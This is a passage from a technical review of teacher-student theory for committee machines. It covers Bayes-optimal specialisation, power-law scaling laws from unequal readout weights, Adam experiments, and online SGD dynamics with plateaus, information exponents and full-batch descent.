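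Barbier and colleagues confirmed this order with Monte Carlo runs started at the teacher's weights, for $d=200$, two hidden layers of 100 units and $\Delta=0.2$. With Gaussian readouts, the student learns the second layer after the first, in a smooth transition near $\alpha_2=2.8$ that starts with the weights attached to the largest readouts on both sides. With equal readouts, the student learns the second layer and the product together, abruptly. The formula again uses a simplified matrix distribution, here for the product, so Barbier and colleagues leave open whether it is exact.

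For three or more layers, they solve only the case where the activation has no linear part either. The student then cannot learn the product of two layers without recovering both, and all layers specialise at the same amount of data. The overlaps are smaller in later layers, and deeper teachers require more examples per layer. They are confident that their formula for this case is exact, and simulations with up to three hidden layers agree with it. The simulations used only $d=50$, except for two of the three-layer results, which used $d=30$ because Monte Carlo runs on larger networks did not move from their starting point.

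### Correlated inputs and images

Real inputs are not independent Gaussian numbers. If they are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, one can rewrite them as independent inputs to a network whose weight vectors have covariance $\Sigma$. For activations without a quadratic part, the theory then needs only one change. For Gaussian weights, the function $\psi$ becomes

$$\psi(x)=\frac12\int\big[xs-\ln(1+xs)\big]\rho_\Sigma(s)\,ds,$$

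where $\rho_\Sigma$ is the density of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. For ReLU the problem remains open, because the correlations give $S$ preferred directions and the known denoising formula no longer applies.

For tanh(2x) networks with $d=150$, Barbier and colleagues found that correlated inputs lower the optimal error, both in theory and in simulations. This is probably because the weights along directions in which the inputs barely vary have little effect on the labels, so the student has fewer weights to learn.

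Barbier and colleagues also used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as inputs. A random tanh(2x) network still generated the labels, so the task was not digit recognition. They reduced each image to 12 × 12 pixels, which gives $d=144$, so the 60,000 training images allow values of $\alpha_2$ up to about 2.9. The theory treats the images as Gaussian vectors with the same covariance, and its predictions matched Monte Carlo runs except at small $\alpha_2$. They attribute the mismatch to a few very large eigenvalues of the image covariance. So few eigenvalues do not change the density $\rho_\Sigma$, so the theory does not account for them, although much of the variation between images lies in the corresponding directions.

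## Hidden units of unequal importance and scaling laws

When the readout weights are unequal, the student learns the hidden units with the largest weights first, so the units specialise at different amounts of data. Each newly learned unit lowers the error a little. If the readout weights fall off as a power law, these small drops together make the error fall as a smooth power law in the number of examples, similar in form to the scaling laws measured in large neural networks.

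### Readout weights as signal strength

From here on the readouts include the factor $1/\sqrt K$, so the labels are

$$y=\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j\,g(h_j)+\sqrt\Delta\,\xi,\qquad \sum_j v_j^2=1,$$

with the units ordered from the largest readout to the smallest. Unit $j$ accounts for a share $v_j^2$ of the variance of the noiseless labels. For a student trying to learn that unit's weights, everything else in the labels that it cannot predict is noise. This noise has variance $\Delta+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the student's own error. With $n$ examples for the unit's $d$ weights, the signal-to-noise ratio is

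$$\text{snr}_j=\frac{n}{d}\,\frac{v_j^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}.$$

Doubling a unit's readout therefore helps as much as four times the data.

In the tanh(2x) network of the previous section, equal readouts gave a single transition at $\alpha_2\approx1.8$. Barbier and colleagues also tested readouts with four equally common values, proportional to ±1 and ±3. Only the magnitude of a readout matters here, so there are two groups of units and two transitions. The same equations give the first at $\alpha_2\approx1$ and the second at a little over 5, so learning starts earlier than with equal readouts but finishes later. The stronger half of the units produces 90 per cent of the label variance, so the second transition lowers the error by only about 0.003.

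With Gaussian readouts there are infinitely many transitions, because each readout size has its own critical amount of data. Barbier and colleagues sorted the units by readout in their Monte Carlo runs, measured the overlap within each group, and found that the results agreed with the theory.

### One small problem for each hidden unit

The theory of Barbier and colleagues requires many units of each readout size. Readouts that follow a power law break this condition because the strongest unit is the only one of its size. Nguyen and Barbier therefore replaced the replica calculation with a leave-one-out argument, which works for any set of readouts as long as the activation has no quadratic part.

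The argument singles out one unit and writes each label as

$$y=v_j\,g(h_j)+R_j+\sqrt\Delta\,\xi,\qquad R_j=\sum_{i\ne j}v_i\,g(h_i).$$

For every example, the student can compute the posterior mean of $R_j$ and subtract it from the label. The remainder is the student's uncertainty about the other units. Nguyen and Barbier treat it as Gaussian noise, independent across examples. Its variance is practically $\varepsilon$, because leaving out one unit changes the total error very little. The student therefore learns a single unit from labels with noise of variance $\Delta+\varepsilon$.

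The same idea then works for a single weight within the unit. Changing one of $d$ weights barely changes $h_j$, so the labels depend on that weight almost linearly. The $n$ labels together amount to one direct observation of the weight with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy is $\text{snr}_j\,G'(q_j)$, where $q_j$ is the unit's overlap with the teacher and $G$ is the function from the previous section that describes the cubic and higher parts of the activation. An observation of accuracy $r$ gives an overlap of $r/(1+r)$, so

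$$\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}=\text{snr}_j\,G'(q_j).$$

If this equation has several solutions, the correct one maximises

$$\text{snr}_j\,G(q)+q+\ln(1-q).$$

Since $G$ starts with a cubic term, the maximum stays at $q=0$ until $\text{snr}_j$ reaches a threshold $\lambda_c$, where the overlap jumps. For $\tanh(2x)$, $\lambda_c$ is about 19 and the overlap jumps to about 0.75.

The units influence each other only through the total error,

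$$\varepsilon=\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j^2\,\big[G(1)-G(q_j)\big].$$

A guess for $\varepsilon$ determines every overlap, and the overlaps give a new value of $\varepsilon$, so the equations for the whole network reduce to a single equation for $\varepsilon$.

This is a physicist's derivation and not a proof. It assumes that each student unit has only tiny overlaps with all but one teacher unit, which Nguyen and Barbier prove only for equal readouts. The equations can also have more than one solution. For equal readouts and the tanh(2x) network above, the single-unit threshold implies a transition at 3.9 examples per weight, while the free entropy puts it at 3.5. The threshold assumes that the noise stays fixed while one unit specialises, but equal units specialise together and reduce the noise for each other. Nguyen and Barbier propose choosing between solutions by maximising

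$$-\frac nd\ln(\Delta+\varepsilon)+\sum_j\big[q_j+\ln(1-q_j)\big],$$

which they call "an educated guess". For equal readouts it agrees with the free entropy of the previous section. In all their experiments the equations had a single solution, so the choice did not arise.

Their Monte Carlo runs with $d=200$ and $K=100$ matched the predicted overlaps for power-law, exponential and more even readouts. The units predicted to be learnable started at the teacher's weights and the others at random, so the runs test the size of the overlaps but not how many units are learnable.

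### Effective width and the power law

Nguyen and Barbier define the effective width $k_c$ as the number of units whose signal-to-noise ratio exceeds the threshold. These units contribute one part of the error, and the remaining units contribute the other.

For a unit far above the threshold, $1-q_j\approx1/(\text{snr}_j\,G'(1))$. Its contribution to the error is then

$$v_j^2\,\big[G(1)-G(q_j)\big]\approx\frac{v_j^2}{\text{snr}_j}=(\Delta+\varepsilon)\,\frac dn.$$

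The readout has dropped out. Every learned unit costs the same, namely its $d$ weights times the noise per example, as in ordinary linear regression. (Just above the threshold the cost is up to 1.4 times higher for tanh(2x).) A unit that the student has not learned contributes its full variance, $v_j^2\,G(1)$. Together,

$$\varepsilon\approx(\Delta+\varepsilon)\,\frac{k_c\,d}{n}+G(1)\sum_{j>k_c}v_j^2.$$

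Now let the readouts fall as $v_j\propto j^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>\frac12$, where $\beta$ is no longer an inverse temperature. The last learnable unit has $v_{k_c}^2$ of order $d/n$, so $k_c^{-2\beta}\sim d/n$ and

$$k_c\sim\Big(\frac nd\Big)^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The first part of the error is then of order $k_c\,d/n\sim(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)-1}$. The second is a sum over the tail of the power law, of order $k_c^{1-2\beta}$, which is the same power of $n/d$. Hence

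$$\varepsilon\sim\Big(\frac nd\Big)^{\frac1{2\beta}-1}.$$

This holds until $n$ is of order $K^{2\beta}d$, when the student can learn the weakest unit. After that, more data only improves the estimates of units the student has already learned, and the error falls as $Kd/n$.

For $\beta=1$, the effective width grows as $\sqrt{n/d}$ and the error falls as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times the data doubles the number of learnable units and halves the error. Solving the full equations for a tanh(2x) teacher with $d=200$, $K=100$ and $\Delta=0.01$ gives:

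| Examples $n$ | Examples per weight | Learnable units, approximately | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2 | 21 | 0.0039 |
| 160,000 | 8 | 47 | 0.0014 |
| 2 million | 100 | 100 | 0.0001 |

The error falls by a factor of 2.7 instead of 2 between the first two rows, mainly because the teacher has only 100 units, so the tail of unlearned units is finite. The last unit becomes learnable at about 650,000 examples.

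How much the hierarchy helps is clearest when width and data grow together, with $K$ proportional to $d$ and $n$ to $d^2$:

| Readouts | Optimal error | Effective width |
|---|---|---|
| All of similar size | constant | order $d$ |
| Power law, $\beta<\frac12$ | constant | order $d$ |
| Power law, $\beta>\frac12$ | order $d^{1/(2\beta)-1}$ | order $d^{1/(2\beta)}$ |
| Exponential decay | order $\ln d/d$ | order $\ln d$ |
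| A fixed number of nonzero readouts | order $1/d$ | constant |

For $\beta<\frac12$ the weakest units together still carry a large share of the variance, so a student that misses them keeps a finite error.

### Students trained with Adam

A student cannot learn anything about the teacher's units beyond $k_c$, whose contribution acts as extra label noise for the student. Nguyen and Barbier argue that the data are then statistically equivalent to data from a noisier teacher with only $k_c$ units. This suggests that a student with fewer units than the teacher may do better than one of full width, whose spare units can only fit noise.

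They tested this with Adam, a form of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The teacher was the one in the first table, with $\beta=1$ in some experiments and 1.2 in others. The students had between 10 and 100 hidden units and learned both layers over 10,000 passes through the data. After each pass, they rescaled the weight vector of every hidden unit to a fixed length. Each result is an average over nine runs.

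At two examples per weight, a narrower student had a lower test error than a full-width one. As the width $k_s$ increased, the error at first fell roughly as $k_s^{1-2\beta}$, as does the variance of the units that a student of that size has to leave out. Beyond a critical width, the error rose again.

To measure how error depends on the amount of data, Nguyen and Barbier compared students of full width, the theoretical width $k_c$, and whichever width gave the lowest error. Near the effective width, the error followed both predicted power laws, with exponents $-\frac12$ and then $-1$ for $\beta=1$, and $-\frac7{12}$ and then $-1$ for $\beta=1.2$. The full-width student had a higher error that fell more steeply at first, because extra data also reduced its overfitting.

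The gap between Adam's error and the Bayes-optimal error was small but never disappeared. With abundant data, Adam left about 5 per cent of the units unlearned, always the weakest ones. For $\beta=1$, five such units add about 0.00003 to the error. This is negligible with fewer examples, but it would be a third of the optimal error at 2 million examples, so the measured error curve flattens.

Nguyen and Barbier found that students did worse when their readouts were fixed at the teacher's values. Fixing the readouts gave the students more information but also made them more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

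To explain why the exponents match, Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that Adam learns a unit once $(n/d)\,v_j^2$ passes a threshold somewhat above the optimal one. A higher threshold shifts the error curve without changing its slope. But their theory gives little reason to expect a fixed threshold in very large networks. If the activation has no quadratic part, $q=0$ remains a local maximum of the free entropy at every signal-to-noise ratio, so a student that starts with no overlap should stay at zero overlap.

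The small size of the networks may have helped training. At $d=200$, random initial weights already have overlaps of around 0.07 with the teacher's. The linear part of tanh also helps the student early in training, because it reveals the vector $\sum_jv_jw_j$. For $\beta=1$ this vector has an overlap of 0.78 with the strongest unit but only 0.008 with the weakest, which could explain why Adam misses the weakest units. Experiments at several values of $d$ would show whether the exponents hold in larger networks.

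For some even activations in narrow networks, approximate message passing is known to need a signal-to-noise ratio above a threshold that rises as the units get weaker, and its error falls with a smaller exponent than the optimal error.

### A scaling law for stochastic gradient descent

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a scaling law for gradient training in a similar model. Their student uses each example for only one step of stochastic gradient descent. The teacher has perpendicular weight vectors and power-law readouts, but it has far fewer hidden units than input dimensions, and its activation is even with no second-order Hermite component. The simplest such activation is the fourth Hermite polynomial.

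In this setting each unit goes through a long search during which its overlap stays close to zero, followed by a sudden rise. A stronger readout shortens the search. At a fixed learning rate $\eta$, the student finds unit $j$ after a number of steps proportional to $j^\beta/\eta$. Once it has learned a unit, that unit no longer contributes to the training error, and the remaining student units are free to find others. After $t$ steps the student knows about $t^{1/\beta}$ units, and the error falls as

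$$t^{(1-2\beta)/\beta}.$$

For $\beta=1$ this is $1/t$, which looks faster than the Bayes-optimal $n^{-1/2}$. The reason is that a learning rate small enough for the weakest units is needlessly small for the strong ones. The curve therefore starts late and falls steeply. If one instead chooses the learning rate for the available number of examples, it can be proportional to $j^{-\beta}$, where $j$ is the last unit the student can reach. Learning that unit then takes a number of examples proportional to $j^{2\beta}$, and the error falls as

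$$n^{(1-2\beta)/(2\beta)}=n^{\frac1{2\beta}-1}.$$

The exponent now agrees with that of Nguyen and Barbier. So does the dependence on the student's width, $k_s^{1-2\beta}$ up to logarithms.

The two laws require very different amounts of data, however. The optimal law depends on the number of examples through $n/d$. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, the law of Ren and colleagues depends on $n/d^3$, divided further by a power of the teacher's width. At $d=200$, the factor $d^2$ alone is 40,000. Gradient descent with fresh examples improves at the optimal rate as data grow, but it needs far more data to reach the same error. The Adam students needed much less data than this, but they reused every example thousands of times and their activation had a linear part.

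### Two hidden layers

The slow power law disappears with a second hidden layer. Nguyen and Barbier extended their theory to teachers with two hidden layers of $K_1$ and $K_2$ units, using an activation with its linear part removed. The student cannot learn one layer without the other, as in the deeper networks of the previous section, whose activations also had no linear part.

The student learns nothing until $n$ is of order $K_1d$, whatever the readouts are. It then learns the first layer and the strongest units of the second layer in a single jump. With one layer and $\beta>\frac12$, the student needs only order $d$ examples to learn the strongest unit.

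After the jump, the error is of order

$$\frac{K_1d}{n}$$

for every set of readouts. All the first-layer units matter equally, so the student has to estimate all $K_1d$ of their weights from the start. This cost is at least comparable to everything the second layer can add. The readouts still determine how many second-layer units the student has learned, about $(n/K_1)^{1/(2\beta)}$ for a power law, but they change the error only by a constant factor.

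The free entropy behind these results is adapted from that of Barbier and colleagues without a separate derivation. Nguyen and Barbier checked the predicted error with Monte Carlo runs for $d=K_1=K_2=100$ and $\beta=1$. The runs started with the first layer and the learnable part of the second at the teacher's weights, so they do not test where the jump occurs.

### Scaling laws in language models

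The error of large language models also falls roughly as a power of the amount of data and the number of weights. Nguyen and Barbier compare their theory with the quantization model, an earlier proposal that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge in order of usefulness and that a network's size limits how many it can hold. The quantization model assumes these properties, but Nguyen and Barbier derive them for the committee machine. They also suggest using $k_c$ to choose a student's width from the amount of data, similar to the rules for balancing model size and data in language models. They do not fit their formula to any language model, and they leave the best use of a fixed computing budget to future work.

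Ren and colleagues derive a rule relating error to compute for their model, where compute is the student's width times the number of training steps. At a fixed learning rate, the best achievable error falls as compute to the power $(1-2\beta)/(1+\beta)$, which is $-\frac13$ for $\beta=0.8$. When they ran gradient descent on the exact average error with 2,048 inputs and 1,024 teacher units, the error fell slightly faster than this, again because a finite teacher has only finitely many weak units. Their main point about larger models is the qualitative one that a network can acquire individual skills abruptly while its total error falls smoothly.

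In both theories the exponent comes from an assumed value of $\beta$. To predict the exponent of a language model, we would need to know how quickly the importance of its features falls off and whether the one-layer formula applies to it. The two-layer calculation gives $1/n$ for every $\beta$, so depth can make the exponent independent of the hierarchy.

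## Theory of stochastic gradient descent in committee machines

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps without computing a posterior. Its theory is simplest when the student uses each example for only one step. The number of steps then equals the number of examples, and the student cannot overfit because every step uses fresh data. A narrow committee trained this way quickly learns the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. It then spends a long time on a plateau where all its units are nearly the same, before they specialise.

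### The equations of Saad and Solla

In the mid-1990s Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, reduced this kind of training to a small set of differential equations. Their teacher and student are soft committees of erf units whose output is the plain sum of the units, without the factor $1/\sqrt K$. For an input $x$, let $h_i$ be the activations of the student's units and $h^*_m$ those of the teacher's. A gradient step on the squared error changes the weights of student unit $i$ by

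$$\Delta w_i=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,\delta_i\,x,\qquad \delta_i=g'(h_i)\Big[\sum_m g(h^*_m)-\sum_j g(h_j)\Big],$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The equations follow the overlaps between student and teacher units and those among the student's own units:

$$R_{im}=\frac{w_i\cdot w^*_m}{d},\qquad Q_{ij}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{d}.$$

The diagonal entries $Q_{ii}$ are the squared lengths of the student's weight vectors, which can change during training. Multiplying the step by $w^*_m/d$ gives the change in $R_{im}$ from one example, $\frac\eta d\,\delta_i h^*_m$. The change in $Q_{ij}$ has two terms of the same kind, $\frac\eta d(\delta_ih_j+\delta_jh_i)$, plus a term from the product of the two steps, which is $\frac{\eta^2}{d}\delta_i\delta_j$ because the squared length of a random input is close to $d$.

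A single example thus moves each overlap by only about $1/d$. It takes on the order of $d$ examples to move one noticeably, and over that many examples the random parts of the changes average out. With $\alpha=n/d$ as a measure of time, the overlaps follow

$$\frac{dR_{im}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\delta_ih^*_m\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ij}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\delta_ih_j+\delta_jh_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_j\rangle,$$

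where the angle brackets now denote an average over inputs.

These averages involve only the activations. Since the input is new, the activations are jointly Gaussian, and $R$ and $Q$ give their covariances (the teacher's vectors are perpendicular). The right-hand sides therefore depend on nothing but the overlaps, so the equations are closed. For erf units one can even do the integrals by hand. The companion paper *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* lists them, and the one needed for $R$ is

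$$\langle g'(u)\,v\,g(w)\rangle=\frac2\pi\,\frac{C_{vw}(1+C_{uu})-C_{uv}C_{uw}}{(1+C_{uu})\sqrt{(1+C_{uu})(1+C_{ww})-C_{uw}^2}},$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are any three activations and $C$ is their covariance matrix.

Physicists derived the equations heuristically, and Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved them in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*. If the student trains on up to a fixed multiple of $d$ examples, its overlaps stay within about $1/\sqrt d$ of the equations' solution on average. The proof assumes that the activation function and its first two derivatives are bounded, which covers erf but not ReLU. In a single training run with 784 inputs and a four-unit teacher, the measured error followed the solution closely.

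### Two hidden units, from start to finish

With $K=2$ there are seven overlaps to follow, four in $R$ and three in $Q$. If the student starts with small random weights, its output is close to zero and its error, with the usual factor ½, is close to 1/3.

In the first stage, both student units move towards the sum of the teacher's two weight vectors, and the error drops quickly. They approach a fixed point where every student-teacher overlap is $1/\sqrt6\approx0.41$ and every entry of $Q$ is 1/3. Since the overlap between the two student vectors equals their squared length, the vectors are identical. They point halfway between the teacher's vectors, at 45 degrees to each, and are a little over half as long. The error at this point is 0.0116.

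The fixed point is a saddle. If one student unit moves slightly towards the first teacher unit and the other towards the second, the error does not change to first order, but the equations amplify the difference. For small $\eta$ and a committee of $K$ units, Saad and Solla find that the difference grows as $e^{\eta\alpha/\tau}$ with

$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}\,(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

For $K=2$ this gives $\tau\approx15.2$.

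The length of the plateau therefore depends on how large the difference was at the start. In a randomly initialised student it is about $1/\sqrt d$, and it has to grow to roughly the size of the overlaps themselves. The number of examples this takes is

$$n\approx\frac{\tau d}{\eta}\,\ln\sqrt d=\frac{\tau}{2\eta}\,d\ln d,$$

up to a correction proportional to $d$. As a rough illustration, take $\eta=0.1$ and $d=10{,}000$. The difference has to grow from 0.01 to about 0.4, which takes around 560 examples per input dimension. With a million inputs it starts at 0.001, and the same growth takes around 910. Halving the learning rate would double both figures.

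In their example with $K=3$, Saad and Solla started with overlaps below $10^{-12}$, which makes the plateau easy to see. Random weights would give overlaps that small only in about $10^{24}$ dimensions.

In the last stage, each student unit turns towards one teacher unit and away from the other. The matched overlaps go to 1, the unmatched ones go to 0, and the error decays exponentially. This requires a learning rate below a maximum, which is about $5.4/K$ for large $K$. Since $\tau$ approaches $2\pi K$, a wide committee of erf units trained at such a rate needs on the order of $K^2d\ln d$ examples to leave the plateau.

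The theorem of Goldt and colleagues fixes $n/d$ before letting $d$ grow, and because of the logarithm, a student with random initial weights never leaves the plateau in that limit. Real networks leave it because they are finite, and small chance differences then matter a great deal. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated how far finite networks deviate from the equations and found the largest deviations at the onset of specialisation. In their example, two student units learn from a teacher with one. At $\eta=0.1$, a network with a clearly asymmetric start needs only a few inputs to keep the correction to the error below 10 per cent, while one with a nearly symmetric start needs about 5,000.

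### Surplus units, learning rate and width

The same equations describe a student with more units than its teacher. Let the teacher have $K$ units and the student $K+L$, and let the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$. If the student trains only its first layer, Goldt and colleagues find that for erf units, small noise and a small learning rate its error settles at

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{\eta\Delta}{2\pi}\Big(L+\frac{K}{\sqrt3}\Big).$$

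More data does not lower this error, because at a fixed learning rate every new noisy label keeps disturbing the weights. Each surplus student unit has no teacher unit to match and fits only noise. With a two-unit teacher, a five-unit student has 3.6 times the error of a two-unit student. Weight decay did not help in any of the experiments, and the error depended on $L$ in the same way when the inputs were images of handwritten digits.

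Training the readout weights as well reverses the result for erf units. Several student units then specialise to the same teacher unit, and their readouts add up to the teacher's. Their sum works like an average of noisy estimates, so the error falls as the student's width grows, and in the simplest case is inversely proportional to it. For ReLU units, the error stayed constant as the width grew. Goldt and colleagues attribute this to a lack of one-to-one specialisation, since one sum of ReLU units is easy to rewrite as another.

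Extra units can also slow training. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), Richert, Worschech and Rosenow found that with suitably normalised outputs, the length of the plateau grows in proportion to the student's width, while the plateau's height stays the same. When the student networks specialised, two or more units could again share a teacher unit.

If the output is the average of the $K$ units instead of their sum, a wide network can use a learning rate that would be too noisy for a narrow one. Averaging makes each unit's step $K$ times smaller, so the noise term in the equation for $Q$ is smaller than the other terms by a factor of order $\eta/K$. Training takes on the order of $Kd/\eta$ examples. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) studies the regimes that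 result when $K$ and $\eta$ both change with $d$. If $\eta/K$ goes to zero, the noise disappears and the student follows the slope of the generalisation error exactly. If the ratio stays fixed, the noise term of Saad and Solla remains and noisy labels leave a residual error. If the ratio grows, the noise term dominates the others.

### One hidden direction and the information exponent

We return to a teacher with one unit to see which features of a task make this training slow. The information exponent $p$ of an activation function $g$ is the degree of the first non-constant term in its Hermite expansion, or in the earlier notation, the smallest $\ell\ge1$ with $\mu_\ell\ne0$. It is 1 for tanh and ReLU, 2 for $z^2$ and $|z|$, and 3 for $z^3-3z$.

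The exponent $p$ determines how strongly the teacher affects the training of a nearly uninformed student. If the student has a small overlap $m$ with the hidden direction, the part of its output that correlates with the labels is of order $m^p$. One step then raises $m$ by about $\frac\eta d\,m^{p-1}$ on average. Each step also adds a random vector to the weights, and rescaling them to their original length shrinks $m$ by about $\frac{\eta^2}{d}m$. For $p\geq2$ the overlap grows only if the increase exceeds this shrinkage, so $\eta$ can be at most of order $m^{p-2}$.

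The overlap starts at $1/\sqrt d$, where the signal is weakest. For $p\ge3$ the largest usable learning rate there is of order $d^{-(p-2)/2}$. Growing out of the starting region takes about $\frac d\eta\,m^{-(p-2)}$ examples, so the total is

$$n\sim d\cdot d^{(p-2)/2}\cdot d^{(p-2)/2}=d^{\,p-1}.$$

For $p=2$ the growth is exponential and takes $d\log d$ examples, and for $p=1$ order $d$ is enough. With 1,000 inputs, learning a hidden direction takes on the order of a million examples if its exponent is 3 and a billion if it is 4. These counts apply to one-pass training and hold up to logarithmic factors. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, credit them to a 2021 paper by Ben Arous and co-workers.

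Many lower bounds for stochastic gradient descent cover only simplified variants, which keep the weights on a sphere or add artificial noise to the gradient. Others use the statistical query framework, in which the learner sees averages over the data with errors that an adversary may choose. The errors in real gradients come from the examples themselves and are not adversarial, so these bounds leave open whether the ordinary algorithm could do better. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved a bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with one example per step and no spherical constraint or added noise. It applies to networks of any depth whose first layer is linear in the input, provided that rare, extreme gradients do not dominate training.

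Their argument compares training to a random walk. While the signal is weak, the weights are a sum of random inputs with random coefficients. This sum has no preferred direction, so its overlap with any given direction stays around $1/\sqrt d$. Training therefore needs at least about $d^{\max(p-1,1)}$ examples, again up to logarithmic factors, even for targets that depend on several hidden directions.

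This bound is weak for committees. A tanh or ReLU committee has a linear part, so its exponent is 1 and the bound is only of order $d$. The bound limits only how soon the student can find a first relevant direction, which is the easy one to find in these committees.

### Why a committee learns in two stages

The student can find the sum of the teacher's weight vectors from the linear part of the labels. This problem has exponent 1, which explains why the first stage is fast. The student needs the higher-order parts of the labels to tell the units apart.

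For two S-shaped units, the next part is cubic. In terms of the scaled sum $s$ and difference $\delta$ of the teacher's activations, it is proportional to

$$(h_1^3-3h_1)+(h_2^3-3h_2)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big[(s^3-3s)+3s\,(\delta^2-1)\big].$$

The last term is cubic in the unknowns before the student has learned $s$ or $\delta$, and only quadratic once it has learned $s$. The second stage therefore behaves like a search with exponent 2, which explains the $d\log d$ scaling of the plateau. A two-unit committee without the linear part would lack this reduction, and its student would need on the order of $d^2$ examples to find the first direction.

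In the general theory for several hidden directions, the leap exponent measures the hardest of these successive steps. As in the two-unit committee, learning some directions can lower the degree of the next ones.

### Wide committees

When $K$ grows in proportion to $d$, the overlaps become too numerous to follow one by one. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) follow their distribution instead. Student and teacher have the same width, equal fixed readouts and an output scaled by $1/\sqrt K$. At first the student-teacher overlaps form a single bell curve of width about $1/\sqrt d$. Treating them as jointly Gaussian gives a closed set of equations for their mean and variance.

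Training now has three stages. The student learns the linear part of the teacher after about $d/\eta$ examples and the quadratic part after about $d^2/\eta$. By then it has the same partial knowledge of the teacher as in the universal solution of the Bayes-optimal theory. Tanh has no quadratic part, so the middle stage is missing.

Specialisation comes last, when some overlaps break away from the bell curve. Let $r$ be the degree of the first nonzero term from the cubic one upwards, so that $r=3$ for tanh and $r=4$ for ReLU. On the plateau, an overlap $\omega$ grows at a rate of about $\eta\,\omega^{r-1}/(Kd)$ per example. The largest overlap of each student unit starts at about $\sqrt{\log K/K}$, since it is the largest of $K$ random numbers. At a fixed learning rate, the time to specialise is then of order

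$$\frac1\eta\,\frac{K^{1+r/2}}{(\log K)^{(r-2)/2}}.$$

This is about $K^{5/2}$ for tanh and $K^3$ for ReLU, while the Bayes-optimal learner specialises at order $K^2$. There is an extra factor of $K$ compared with a single teacher unit of the same exponent, because each unit contributes only a small part of the output.

The result for tanh is also consistent with the $K^2d\ln d$ result for narrow committees. In a narrow network, the shared plateau overlap of about $1/K$ is larger than the random differences of about $1/\sqrt d$ and makes them grow exponentially. In a wide network, the random differences are larger than the shared overlap and grow without it.

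Zhou and colleagues tested the formula on networks of up to 560 inputs and 560 hidden units at $\eta=0.1$, with $r$ from 3 to 6, and the measured times followed it closely. But they also calculate that, because of gradient noise, the largest admissible learning rate shrinks as the network grows. A student that lowers its rate accordingly needs about $K^r$ examples, up to logarithms, which means $K^3$ for tanh and $K^4$ for ReLU. They attribute the absence of this effect in their experiments to the linear and quadratic parts, which, once learned, keep correcting the random disturbances of the weights. For ReLU this correction raises the admissible learning rate by a factor of about 75, but it does not change how the limit depends on $K$, so the formula's smaller power of $K$ could fail in networks larger than those they tested.

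The shape of the activation also affects where training ends. In a ReLU student, some units end up pointing away from their teacher units, as in the anti-specialised state of the equilibrium theory. If the readouts are fixed, the student then gets stuck at a nonzero error. In a tanh student, all units end up correctly aligned.

### Using examples twice

One-pass training is a reasonable model when data are plentiful, but most training sets are used many times. Reusing data can change the power of $d$. Applying a function $T$ to the labels before learning can sometimes make a hard problem easy. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any choice of $T$ can achieve.

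For example, the labels $y=z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the teacher's activation, are uncorrelated with $z$ and have information exponent 3. However, $y$ exceeds 2 only when $z$ does, so replacing each label with 1 if it is above 2 and 0 otherwise gives labels that correlate with $z$. The generative exponent is therefore 1. If the labels are an even function of $z$, any function of them is also even, so the generative exponent is at least 2.

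| Activation | Information exponent | One-pass examples | Generative exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, ReLU | 1 | $d$ | 1 |
| $z^2$, $\lvert z\rvert$ | 2 | $d\log d$ | 2 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 1 |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 2 |

Gradient descent applies such a function by itself when it uses an example twice. In the simplest version, the first step adds $\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,y\,g'(h)\,x$ to the student's weights. When the same example returns, its activation is no longer $h$ but about $h+\eta\,y\,g'(h)$, since $|x|^2\approx d$. The second step is therefore proportional to

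$$y\,g'\big(h+\eta\,y\,g'(h)\big)=y\,g'(h)+\eta\,y^2g'(h)\,g''(h)+\dots$$

and contains higher powers of the label. For $y=z^3-3z$, the square of the label has information exponent 2 and its cube has exponent 1. With new examples, the second activation would not depend on the label in this way.

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, credit this discovery to three papers from 2024. They also note that one-pass descent with a modified loss function achieves the same gain, so the second pass is not strictly necessary. They add that for even functions the exponent stays at 2 or more, so this mechanism cannot remove the factor $\log d$.

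### Full-batch descent

Kovačević and colleagues asked whether using all the data in every step can remove the $\log d$ factor. They studied one hidden direction with quadratic labels, $y=z^2$, for which one-pass descent needs about $d\log d$ examples and the best possible method needs only order $d$. They first trained a student of fixed length to maximise the correlation between its outputs and the labels. With plain quadratic units, full-batch descent does no better than one-pass descent, since the student's overlap with the hidden direction goes to zero if $n$ is much smaller than $d\log d$.

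A few extreme examples can determine the direction the student learns. In this setting, descent converges to the leading eigenvector of the matrix $\sum_\mu y_\mu x_\mu x_\mu^{\mathsf T}$. The hidden direction contributes about $3n$ to this matrix, while the example with the largest label, roughly $2\ln n$, contributes about $2d\ln n$ along its own input vector. With too few examples, the second contribution is larger, and the student aligns with that one training input.

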